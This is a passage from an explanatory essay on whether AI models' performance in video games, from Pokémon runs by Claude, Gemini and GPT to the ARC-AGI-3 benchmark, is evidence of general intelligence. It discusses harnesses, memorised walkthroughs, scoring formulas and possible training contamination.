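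The DQN's success should have raised a forecast of AGI only modestly. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI within twenty years a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and thought the DQN's success was 1.5 times as likely if AGI was that close as if it wasn't. The odds would rise to 1.5 to 9, a chance of about 14%. These numbers are invented, and someone who already expected neural networks to master Atari should have raised their forecast less. A new hand-written Pac-Man program would have left the forecast at 10%.

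## Language models playing commercial video games

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train their language models to write, answer questions and use software. Nobody designed them to play Pokémon, but models from all three companies have finished a Pokémon game. This looks like better evidence of generality than a Pac-Man bot's high score, because no programmer gave the models rules for how to win. However, a model's training data probably include guides to any famous game, and its harness, the software that connects it to the game, may handle part of the play.

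Pokémon Red and Blue are role-playing games from the 1990s. The player walks from town to town, catches creatures, trains them to fight, and earns eight badges by beating eight gym leaders. The story mostly happens in a fixed order, and a player who loses a battle can try again. But the game takes dozens of hours, so the player has to remember places and keep several goals in mind.

### Claude's first attempts

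In February 2025 David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, started a livestream of the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. A software harness sent Claude screenshots and some text from the game's memory. It also provided a navigation tool, files for notes, and a second copy of Claude that checked the notes.

In its best run from this period, Claude earned three badges in 35,000 actions, each a round of reasoning followed by button presses. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an essay from early 2025, Julian Bradshaw estimates that this took about 140 hours. People who report their times online finish the whole game in 26 hours on average.

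On its second attempt, Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few levels. It saw poorly and inched along solid walls looking for exits. It eventually got out, but then walked in circles and kept entering the same buildings. The attempt ended because it never realised that it had to talk to a character named Bill. On the third attempt, after losing a battle, Claude wrongly concluded that it had already crossed Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the route. Those notes were its only lasting memory, so some viewers compared it to a person with amnesia.

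Bradshaw thought the main problem was "executive function", the ability to plan, set priorities and pursue several goals at once. Claude could train its creatures or advance through the game, but could not sensibly combine the two. He suspected that AI would need a new paradigm to reach AGI within two years.

Bradshaw also thought Claude played worse than a six-year-old. A reader objected that children get stuck too, and recalled not being able to leave the game's first room at eight or nine because the exit looked like a rug. The reader also doubted that an average person would finish in 26 hours, since people who record their times tend to be keen players. Bradshaw replied that people who get stuck soon try something else. Nobody had streamed a six-year-old playing under the same conditions, so they could not settle the question.

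### How much the harness contributed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, in May 2025. Joel Zhang, who ran the attempt, had built a custom harness with a text map that filled in as the model explored, so the model did not have to rely on the picture alone to work out where it could walk. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 later finished Pokémon games with harnesses of their own.

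| Player | Game | Result | Actions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Three badges | 35,000 | About 140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished | 106,505 | 813 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, later run | Blue | Finished | – | 406 |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished | 6,470 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Finished | 9,454 | 108 |
| People who report their times | Red | Finished | – | 26 |

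Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) warn in *The PokeAgent Challenge* against ranking models by such figures, because the games and harnesses differed and one model's "step" may cover more play than another's. In 2025 they ran a contest with a common task, reaching and beating the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. The game did not pause while a model was thinking.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
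|---|---|
| Expert human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Winning entry | 40 minutes |
| Average person | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry with a language model choosing the moves | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the organisers' harness | Between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes |

Without a harness, the language models made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. Harnesses that companies had built for programming did not fix this, but the same models succeeded with the organisers' Pokémon harness.

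The winning team, Heatz, used a language model to divide the task into parts and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The fastest player was therefore a narrow system, although the team had used a general one to help build it.

Anthropic's harness stayed comparatively simple, and its models took much longer to finish Pokémon Red. Late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could recognise doors and important buildings, but it spent about 8,000 steps circling a gym without noticing a tree it had to cut down. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, near the end of the game, and Opus 4.7 finally beat the game.

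In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes how note-keeping improved over this period. In 14,000 steps, an early Claude model wrote 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten well-organised files, one of which listed lessons from its own mistakes. Anthropic had also changed the harness by the time Opus 4.7 won, adding tools for zooming in and saving screenshots and removing the second model that checked the notes.

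### Claude Fable 5 and the remembered walkthrough

In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots. The model had no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Anthropic did not publish how many actions or attempts the model needed, or how much the run cost.

Playing from screenshots alone was much harder than the conditions most earlier models had faced. qingze examined nine well-known open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon and found that only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. On VideoGameBench, a 2025 test that used raw screenshots, the best models completed 0.48% of the games.

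In July 2026, qingze tried to reproduce Anthropic's result. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the record of what had happened. The game was a Chinese fan translation and ran in real time.

Fable 5 earned the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The run stopped at 2,000 turns, after 6 hours and 45 minutes. By qingze's estimate, a person would get as far in two and a half to three hours. The run supports Anthropic's claim about the thin harness, though qingze did not pay for the rest of the game.

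The model's written reasoning showed that it had played so well by using information about the game from its training. On turn 78, it wrote that its rival would pick the creature Charmander and start a fight, and that it should then go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219, so the name could only have come from the model's training.

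The instructions told Fable 5 not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon. It checked its expectations against the screen but kept using them. It read place names in Chinese and wrote them in English in its notes. When an ordinary opponent appeared on Route 3, the model recognised his opening line and tried to remember which creatures he had.

Knowing a game in advance is fair, and many people play with a guide. One reader of Bradshaw's essay suggested that the fair human comparison was someone who had read everything on the internet about Pokémon. Fable 5 still had to find its character in the picture, choose the right buttons and recover from mistakes thousands of times, which earlier models could not do reliably. But a model that follows remembered guides well and plays unfamiliar games badly would also do well at FireRed, so the win is only weak evidence that Fable 5 can play unfamiliar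 games.

qingze also had Fable 5 play Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region. In 763 turns, including some restarts, it never got across the first route. qingze thinks the model remembered this region in less detail. That may be true, but guides to Crystal are plentiful too, and one failed run could have other causes.

### A Pokémon game with almost no guides

qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, reports a better test. Pokémon Team Rocket Edition is an obscure fan-made game in which the player works for the criminals who are the enemies in the official games. qingze believes that it is essentially absent from Fable 5's training data. The model, the harness and the limit of 2,000 turns were the same as in the FireRed run.

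| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and part of the next route | Middle of the first mission |
| Estimated human time for the same progress | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Time the model took | 6 hours 45 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's writing | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |

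By these estimates, Fable 5 took two to three times as long as a person in FireRed and about nine to thirteen times as long in the unfamiliar game. On turn 456, it walked past a Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their creatures. More than a thousand turns later, a character sent it to that building, but it went back to its base and was still guessing where the building was when the run ended.

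The model learned that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its creatures and won. qingze concludes that the model's main weakness was turning pictures into a map of its surroundings. It had begun to describe a map in its notes, using symbols it had made up.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. Team Rocket Edition begins in a warehouse maze that is harder than FireRed's first town, so a person new to both games might also progress more slowly there. The human times are estimates, and Fable 5 played each game only once. Team Rocket Edition was also partly familiar, since it reuses parts of FireRed, and the model recalled that the original warehouse had doors with passwords. qingze plans to try FireRed with only its map rearranged, which would make remembered directions wrong.

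### Pokémon battles and other benchmarks

Battling another person is a different kind of test from playing through the story. Both players choose their moves at the same time, chance affects the results, and neither can see the other's whole team at first. In Karten and colleagues' contest, programs that used reinforcement learning or search beat the language models, and the strongest specialised programs were competitive with top human players.

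Karten and colleagues also examined whether models that were good at battles did well on other tests. They compared the battle results of 16 models with a collection of scores on 49 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated a rank correlation with battling, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations had an average size of 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. Two factors could explain 91% of the variation in scores on the standard benchmarks, but only 27% of the variation in battling.

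They describe battling as "nearly orthogonal", or almost unrelated, to standard benchmarks, which is too strong. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce correlations averaging only about 0.2 in size with 16 models. The sample is also small enough that a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. The results are better evidence that the usual benchmarks leave out part of what battling requires.

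In *Lmgame-Bench*, Hu et al. (2026) tested 13 models on a different set of games and found that individual games do correspond to core language-model abilities. Both studies can be right, because a puzzle game may require much the same reasoning as a mathematics problem, while a Pokémon battle requires guessing what an opponent is hiding.

A low correlation does not make a game a good test of general intelligence, since juggling would probably have a low correlation with mathematics too. Karten and colleagues make a better argument from how the models lost. After a small mistake, weaker models often made a series of worse ones and lost battles that they could still have won. Most benchmarks miss this weakness because they consist of separate questions, and a bad answer to one does not make the next harder.

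### Competitions with unseen games

When a language model plays a famous game well, it is hard to tell whether it is learning the game or remembering it from training data. Researchers met a similar problem before language models could play games. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, points out that the number of Atari games is limited, so developers can adjust a whole system until it does well on the ones they know it will face.

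Julian Togelius, who in 2011 had helped propose random sampling of games as an intelligence test, and his colleagues responded with a competition that became known as General Video Game AI. The organisers wrote small arcade games in a game description language, which let them produce new ones quickly. Entrants submitted their programs without seeing the games used to decide the result. *General Video Game AI* (2018) describes a framework with several tracks, some for playing games and some for generating parts of them.

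In the planning tracks, a program received a working copy of each game and could try moves in it before choosing one. Many entrants therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which works on any game that a program can simulate. These tracks rewarded general methods, but they did not require programs to find out what the actions do, which is one of the hardest parts of learning a new game.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the GVGAI framework for language models. In an interview summarised by NYU's Tandon School of Engineering in *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius, one of the researchers, said of the models, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

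### The AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, tested language models on new versions of popular games and gave people the same games for comparison. They prepared the test in the following way:

1. They collected popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games.
2. They kept games with good ratings and many reviews. A language model then chose those that would work in a few minutes of play, could produce a score and did not need much specialised knowledge.
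3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game that a player could control with a keyboard.
4. The researchers played the new versions and told the model what to fix. A game took about half an hour to produce.
5. Three people rated how much each game required of seven abilities, such as memory, planning and physical reasoning.

The result was 100 games. The researchers released only ten of them, so that developers could not train models on the rest.

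Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The models could not react in real time, so the game paused after every second. The model then received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and planned its actions for the next second in five steps of 0.2 seconds.

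To compare games with different scoring, Ying and colleagues calculated

100 × model's score ÷ median human score

and counted anything below 1 as 1 and anything above 10,000 as 10,000. They then took the geometric mean, which means multiplying the 100 results together and taking the 100th root. Results of 100, 10 and 1 on three games would have a geometric mean of 10, while their ordinary average is 37. This keeps a huge score on one game from hiding failures on the others.

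The best model scored 8.5, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. Results varied widely between games, so 8.5 does not mean that the models typically scored 8.5% of what people did. On 30–40% of the games, they scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they scored 10–30% of it, and on a few easy games they beat the typical person.

The headline number also depends on counting zero as 1. A model that scored zero on 35 games and 27% of the human median on the other 65 would get a geometric mean of about 8.5. With a minimum of 0.1, it would get 3.8. The size of the gap changes, but people are far ahead with either minimum.

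The models did worst on games that required memory, planning and "world-model learning" (working out how an unfamiliar game behaves). They performed nearly as well as typical people only on games that required a lot of a single ability, and did much worse when a game required several together.

Slow reactions do not seem to explain this. The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where timing hardly matters. They also had more time to think, since many spent at least 20 minutes on a game that people played in two. But two minutes of play shows only how quickly a player gets started, not what a model could learn in ten hours.

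### Intelligence as skill at all human games

Ying and colleagues present their 100 games as a first sample from the "Multiverse of Human Games", which contains every game that people could design and other people could enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. They propose to measure progress toward human-like general intelligence by how well a machine learns games from this collection, compared with a typical person given the same playing time.

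They argue that people invent games partly as practice for life. Some games involve planning a war, others reading an opponent's intentions or moving through a dangerous place. A machine that could learn all games as well as people do would therefore need most of the abilities people use outside games.

Weighting games by human interest avoids two problems with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which includes many environments that matter to nobody and depends on the choice of programming language. This weighting suits a definition of AGI that refers to human abilities, but it creates a new measurement problem, because nobody can list all the games people might enjoy, let alone say how likely each one is. App-store charts record what people currently download, and the first 100 games left out long stories, mouse controls and games like poker. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their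 sample covers only a small part of the full range of games.

Another objection is that fun is a strange requirement, because much useful work is tedious and game designers remove the tedious parts. A machine could learn every enjoyable game and still be unreliable at checking a thousand invoices. Some people do enjoy games about farming, driving lorries or running a hospital, but even those games usually keep score and show the player what to do next, which an employer may not.

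Games also favour players who share human habits. Designers test a game on people and change whatever confuses them, so doors look like doors and glowing objects seem worth picking up. Someone who rarely plays video games can get stuck in a tutorial because they don't know these conventions. A machine may fail for the same reason, and its low score would then partly reflect unfamiliarity with human culture. This is acceptable in a test of *human-like* intelligence, but it matters more if AGI only has to be as broadly capable as a person, by whatever means.

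*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) adds the objection that even a new game usually keeps the same rules throughout. The paper proposes games whose rules change during play without warning, where the agent has no earlier data and no copy of the game to experiment in. The Multiverse could include such games as long as people enjoyed them, so the objection is more a reason to choose the sample carefully than a reason to reject the idea.

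### A challenge from Togelius, Yannakakis and Earle

In early 2026, Togelius, Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle proposed a more demanding test in a position paper. An AI system would have to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without having trained on them and with no more playing time than a person would need. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this. They also wrote that a language model playing a game it has not seen will meet "almost certain failure".

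NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* explains why AI struggles with unfamiliar games. Reinforcement learning tends to produce experts in the exact situations they trained on. Planning needs a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games cannot provide. Language models learn mainly from text and have seen few records of what happens after each action in a game, so their successes at famous games often depend on a harness built for that game.

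Togelius and his co-authors also explain why the same models are so good at programming. They regard it as a kind of game that the models have practised extensively, since code has clear rules and running it gives immediate feedback. This fits Simon's account of well-structured problems. It also means that a model that fails at a new video game may still be very capable in other areas.

Their argument about practice time is weaker. According to Popular Science, they cite a reinforcement learner that needed about four million keyboard actions, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually understand a new one in under ten hours. That is about four times as long, and EfficientZero had already learned many Atari games in two hours each. The greater difficulty is learning a long, complicated game that the system's builders did not prepare for.

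SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the most direct challenge to the claim that failure is nearly certain. It combines the Gemini language model with training on 3D games. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports tests in two games left out of that training, ASKA and Minecraft. SIMA 2 completed some non-trivial tasks in both and did better than its predecessor, SIMA 1.

DeepMind also gave some of the tasks to people who had never played these games. They succeeded on only about 32% of the ASKA tasks and 19% of the Minecraft tasks, so a low score in an unfamiliar game does not necessarily indicate poor learning. The researchers concluded that SIMA 2's ability to handle new games was approaching that of a first-time human player.

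SIMA 2 does not yet solve the challenge, because it attempted separate tasks and Togelius and his co-authors want a system that can win a whole game. SIMA 2 was not trained on Minecraft, but Gemini's training data very probably included a great deal of text about it. ASKA is therefore a better test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game.

Fable 5's run in Team Rocket Edition, in the second half of 2026, was closer to what the challenge requires. The model understood its mission, won battles and learned from some of its mistakes, but it was about ten times slower than a person and got through roughly 1% of the game. "Almost certain failure" is therefore too strong if failure means making no progress, but the claim holds if success means winning in the time a person would take. In August 2026 Google DeepMind was still describing possible uses of a general gaming agent for game studios, such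 as testing a game that changes every day.

Others have started looking for games that would make a fair test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, chose Earthborne Rangers, a long and fairly obscure card game. It can be played in text, which helps rule out poor vision as the main cause of a bad result. The programmer vjeux beat the Steam game Gambonanza in around two hours on a first, casual attempt, and has offered $10,000 for an AI that can beat it by itself and without prior knowledge.

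None of these results involves the strongest models of late 2026, and predictions about game-playing models have quickly become outdated. Fable 5 finished FireRed with a much simpler harness less than a year and a half after Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon for 78 hours. Bradshaw had suspected that better planning would need a new paradigm, but Fable 5 is still a language model that keeps notes. But its training had prepared it well for Pokémon, so the speed of progress there is a poor guide to how soon a model will be able to win a game that nobody has written about.

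## Games with no stated rules: the ARC-AGI-3 test

A language model that has read many guides to Pokémon can finish the game without being good at learning games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued more generally that developers can produce skill at any fixed task by building knowledge of the task into a system or giving it huge amounts of practice. A high score then reflects that preparation and is a poor guide to how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet thought that beating people at chess or a video game in this way was not progress toward general intelligence.

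### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead. By his definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and less experience to become skilled at a range of tasks, especially tasks that differ a lot from what it practised. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task that a system masters adds

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

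- *Priors* are whatever the system contains before any practice that helps with the task.
- *Experience* is the information about the task that it receives while practising.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the solution it has to work out for itself because the practice did not cover it.

Suppose two programs become equally good at a new version of Pac-Man with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The second had priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 5.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 5.5) = 0.1, a tenth as much for the same skill. These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate the real ones, because Chollet defines all three quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

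A program scored 999,990 points at *Ms. Pac-Man* by repeating stored moves. The formula gives no credit for this score because the test games were identical to the practice games, which made the generalisation difficulty zero. Universal intelligence, by contrast, counts the rewards an agent earns regardless of how much its builders put into it.

This definition is hard to apply to language models, because their training on much of the internet could count as priors or as experience, and either would make the denominator enormous. People have priors too, from evolution and childhood. To work around this, Chollet chose tasks where the only helpful priors are a few basic ones that both people and machines can be expected to have. He took these priors from psychologists' work on "core knowledge", which includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things act with a goal.

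His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consisted of static puzzles. The solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other, and applied it to a new grid. Language models did poorly on these puzzles until late 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to solve them. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

Chollet and Mike Knoop had by then founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation suspects that the leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colour that ARC assigns to each number in a grid, although the prompt neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC. A developer can also raise a model's skill through more training, by having it invent puzzles, solve them and train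 on the answers that pass an automatic check.

### Playing without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do, which objects matter or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

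Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numerals, pictures of familiar things and conventions like green for "go", so players get none of the cultural hints found in commercial games.

The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. As a check, they asked whether a program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

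Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a testing centre in San Francisco, usually for up to 20 minutes. The foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten, working separately, finished every level on their first attempt. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidates, and half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. A game could be included even if eight of the ten testers failed it, though six or more finished many of the games.

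### The scoring formula

The official score, *relative human action efficiency* (RHAE), counts moves in the game but not any thinking between them. Restarting a level counts as a move (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the person in the middle as the baseline. With an even number of people, it uses the slower of the middle two. If *h* is that person's number of actions and *a* is the agent's, then

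level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and h ÷ a]²

A level that the agent does not complete scores 0. Suppose the person took 20 actions and the agent took 25. The ratio is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8, so the level score is 0.8² = 64%. An agent that took 40 actions would get 25%. The foundation stops an agent after five times the human number of actions, when completing the level would score only 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An agent that scores 100%, 64% and 25% on the first three levels and then gets stuck has a game score of

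(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 0.202, or about 20%

The agent's score for a game cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels it completed divided by the combined weight of all levels, however efficiently it plays. Here that limit is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. The final result is the average of the scores for all games.

The text of the foundation's description gives 115% as the highest possible score for a level, but the equation caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. With either limit, an agent can make up for slight inefficiency on one level by being very efficient on another, so it can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level.

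A score also differs from the share of levels completed. An agent could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching people on most levels but failing some of the later ones.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 has three sets of games, and a score on one set can't stand in for a score on another. The 25 *public* games are deliberately easier. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in them. The foundation keeps 55 *semi-private* games for testing commercial models and 55 *private* games for its competition. It never treats a result on the public games as progress toward AGI. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

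*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games in March 2026 and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports semi-private scores of 62.7% with the foundation's "standard" harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves more of the model's earlier work.

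ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, and that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results table also lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, and it lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. The table does not separate scores by harness, so the standard-harness scores for these two models come only from Faisal.

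| Month (2026) | Model | Standard or earlier harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### What the model remembers between moves

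At first the foundation gave every model the same short prompt, with instructions to win the game and a note that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. That reply did not include the model's reasoning. According to Noqta, a technology site that relayed OpenAI's complaints, a model's history could show that it had moved a purple block but not the hypothesis behind the move. The harness also deleted the oldest material once a conversation passed about 175,000 characters, enough for only about 42 screens even at one character per square.

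OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that the company already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, *compaction*, condenses the older part of a long conversation so that the model can keep using it. Noqta reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output per game.

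Chollet accepted part of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness that somebody builds for the test or that contains knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are open to all of a provider's customers. The foundation now uses two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as follows:

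- The standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep.
- The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. Outsiders can't read that state.

The case for the adapter is that memory is part of any agent. Wiping a person's memory after every move and leaving them a notepad would be a poor way to test whether they can learn a game. Claude had much the same handicap in its early attempts at Pokémon. The adapter contains no advice about grids, keys or goals, so a model can't learn from it how any of the games work.

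The argument against using adapters is that a harness that decides what to preserve does some of the agent's work. The standard harness allows notes, and working out what to write down is a useful ability. A person with a notepad might do quite well. Each company also supplies its own memory software, so a comparison with adapters partly compares that software. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but loses by about two with adapters.

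The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this second view, and its headline goes too far. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones. Most of that difference must come from the model. Still, Astra achieved its 99.9% with the help of OpenAI's memory software. The standard score is also useful because it shows how well a model copes when it has to rely on its own notes.

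Other harnesses contribute much more than memory. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that researchers had developed on three of the public games. In a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In yet another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. People had evidently built into the harness a strategy that suited some games and not others.

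Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes a program that imitates the game, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Their best score on the public games was 98.98%, using Claude Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5 on the games where Opus 4.8 had scored below 80. They kept the better result for each game, which raises the total a little, and ARC Prize has not verified the score. The model still had to discover every rule, but people had told it to work like a physicist. A high score with a harness like this is weak evidence that the model itself is intelligent, and better evidence that the method is useful.

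The foundation expected good methods to move from harnesses into the models. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into a model. Something similar seems to have happened with writing down a game's rules.

### Turning a game into a few symbols

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize reviewed 160 game recordings, along with the models' reasoning, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what an action did, such as moving an object, but could still form the wrong idea of the game as a whole.

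Claude Opus 5 did better partly because it began treating the games as algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections without help. It also solved five games that no model had solved before.

Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces ARC Prize's example from the game s5i5, where Astra's notes include "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". The notes record the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the parts attached to it. Astra also listed which control performed each operation.

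A simple invented case shows why this saves moves. Suppose an arm can point in four directions, numbered 0 to 3, and pressing a key turns it one step. An agent that has worked this out can write

new direction = (old direction + number of presses) mod 4

where "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. If the arm is at 2 and has to reach 1, the agent needs three presses, because 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 mod 4 = 1. It can find this without touching the key. An agent without the rule has to press and look. The rule also replaces a picture of 4,096 squares with a single number, so the agent can compare long sequences of moves in its reasoning, where they cost nothing under RHAE.

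The AIXI approximation also planned with a learned model, but it needed tens of thousands of Pac-Man moves to learn it. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which is consistent with its run with the adapter.

Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called the result vindicating. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works, and that the key question is how robust the ability is. A system can also write down a sensible rule and choose its moves on some other basis, so the written rules don't prove that it followed them. But without a fairly accurate model of these games, it is hard to win them in fewer moves than a person needs, so the system probably did use its shorthand to choose its moves.

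### What near-perfect play is evidence of

Astra's result is much better evidence of generality than any Pac-Man score, because the developers had not seen the 55 games and no guide to them existed. Narrower methods had done badly on such games. In a 2025 trial with three hidden games, the winner used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58%, and the runner-up scored 6.71%. Both searched for solutions by trying as many actions as they could.

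The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% in less than two months could have three other explanations. First, some of the semi-private games may have leaked. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of this, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company's computers. A model that had already learned the solutions could easily play in fewer moves than most people. But Anthropic's and Google's models also scored above 97% in the autumn, and there is no sign that all three companies obtained the games.

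The private games are safer because competitors have to submit programs that run without internet access. Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. These programs run on far less hardware than Astra, so their lower scores do not show that Astra had an unfair advantage, but they do show that much cheaper systems can do well on hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open language model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card. It saved the rules it had confirmed and the hypotheses it had rejected in files, learned nothing permanent from the test games, and scored 75.56 on the leaderboard visible to competitors during the contest.

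The second explanation, that companies trained their models on large numbers of similar games, is harder to dismiss. The foundation had warned against this in March and suspected it had already happened with the still puzzles. The foundation says the hidden games differ from the public ones, but a company could generate thousands of games with many different rules. If one did, the result would still show skill at new games of this type, since each hidden game had its own rules to discover. It would show much less about learning in general, and by Chollet's definition the extra training would count against the model.

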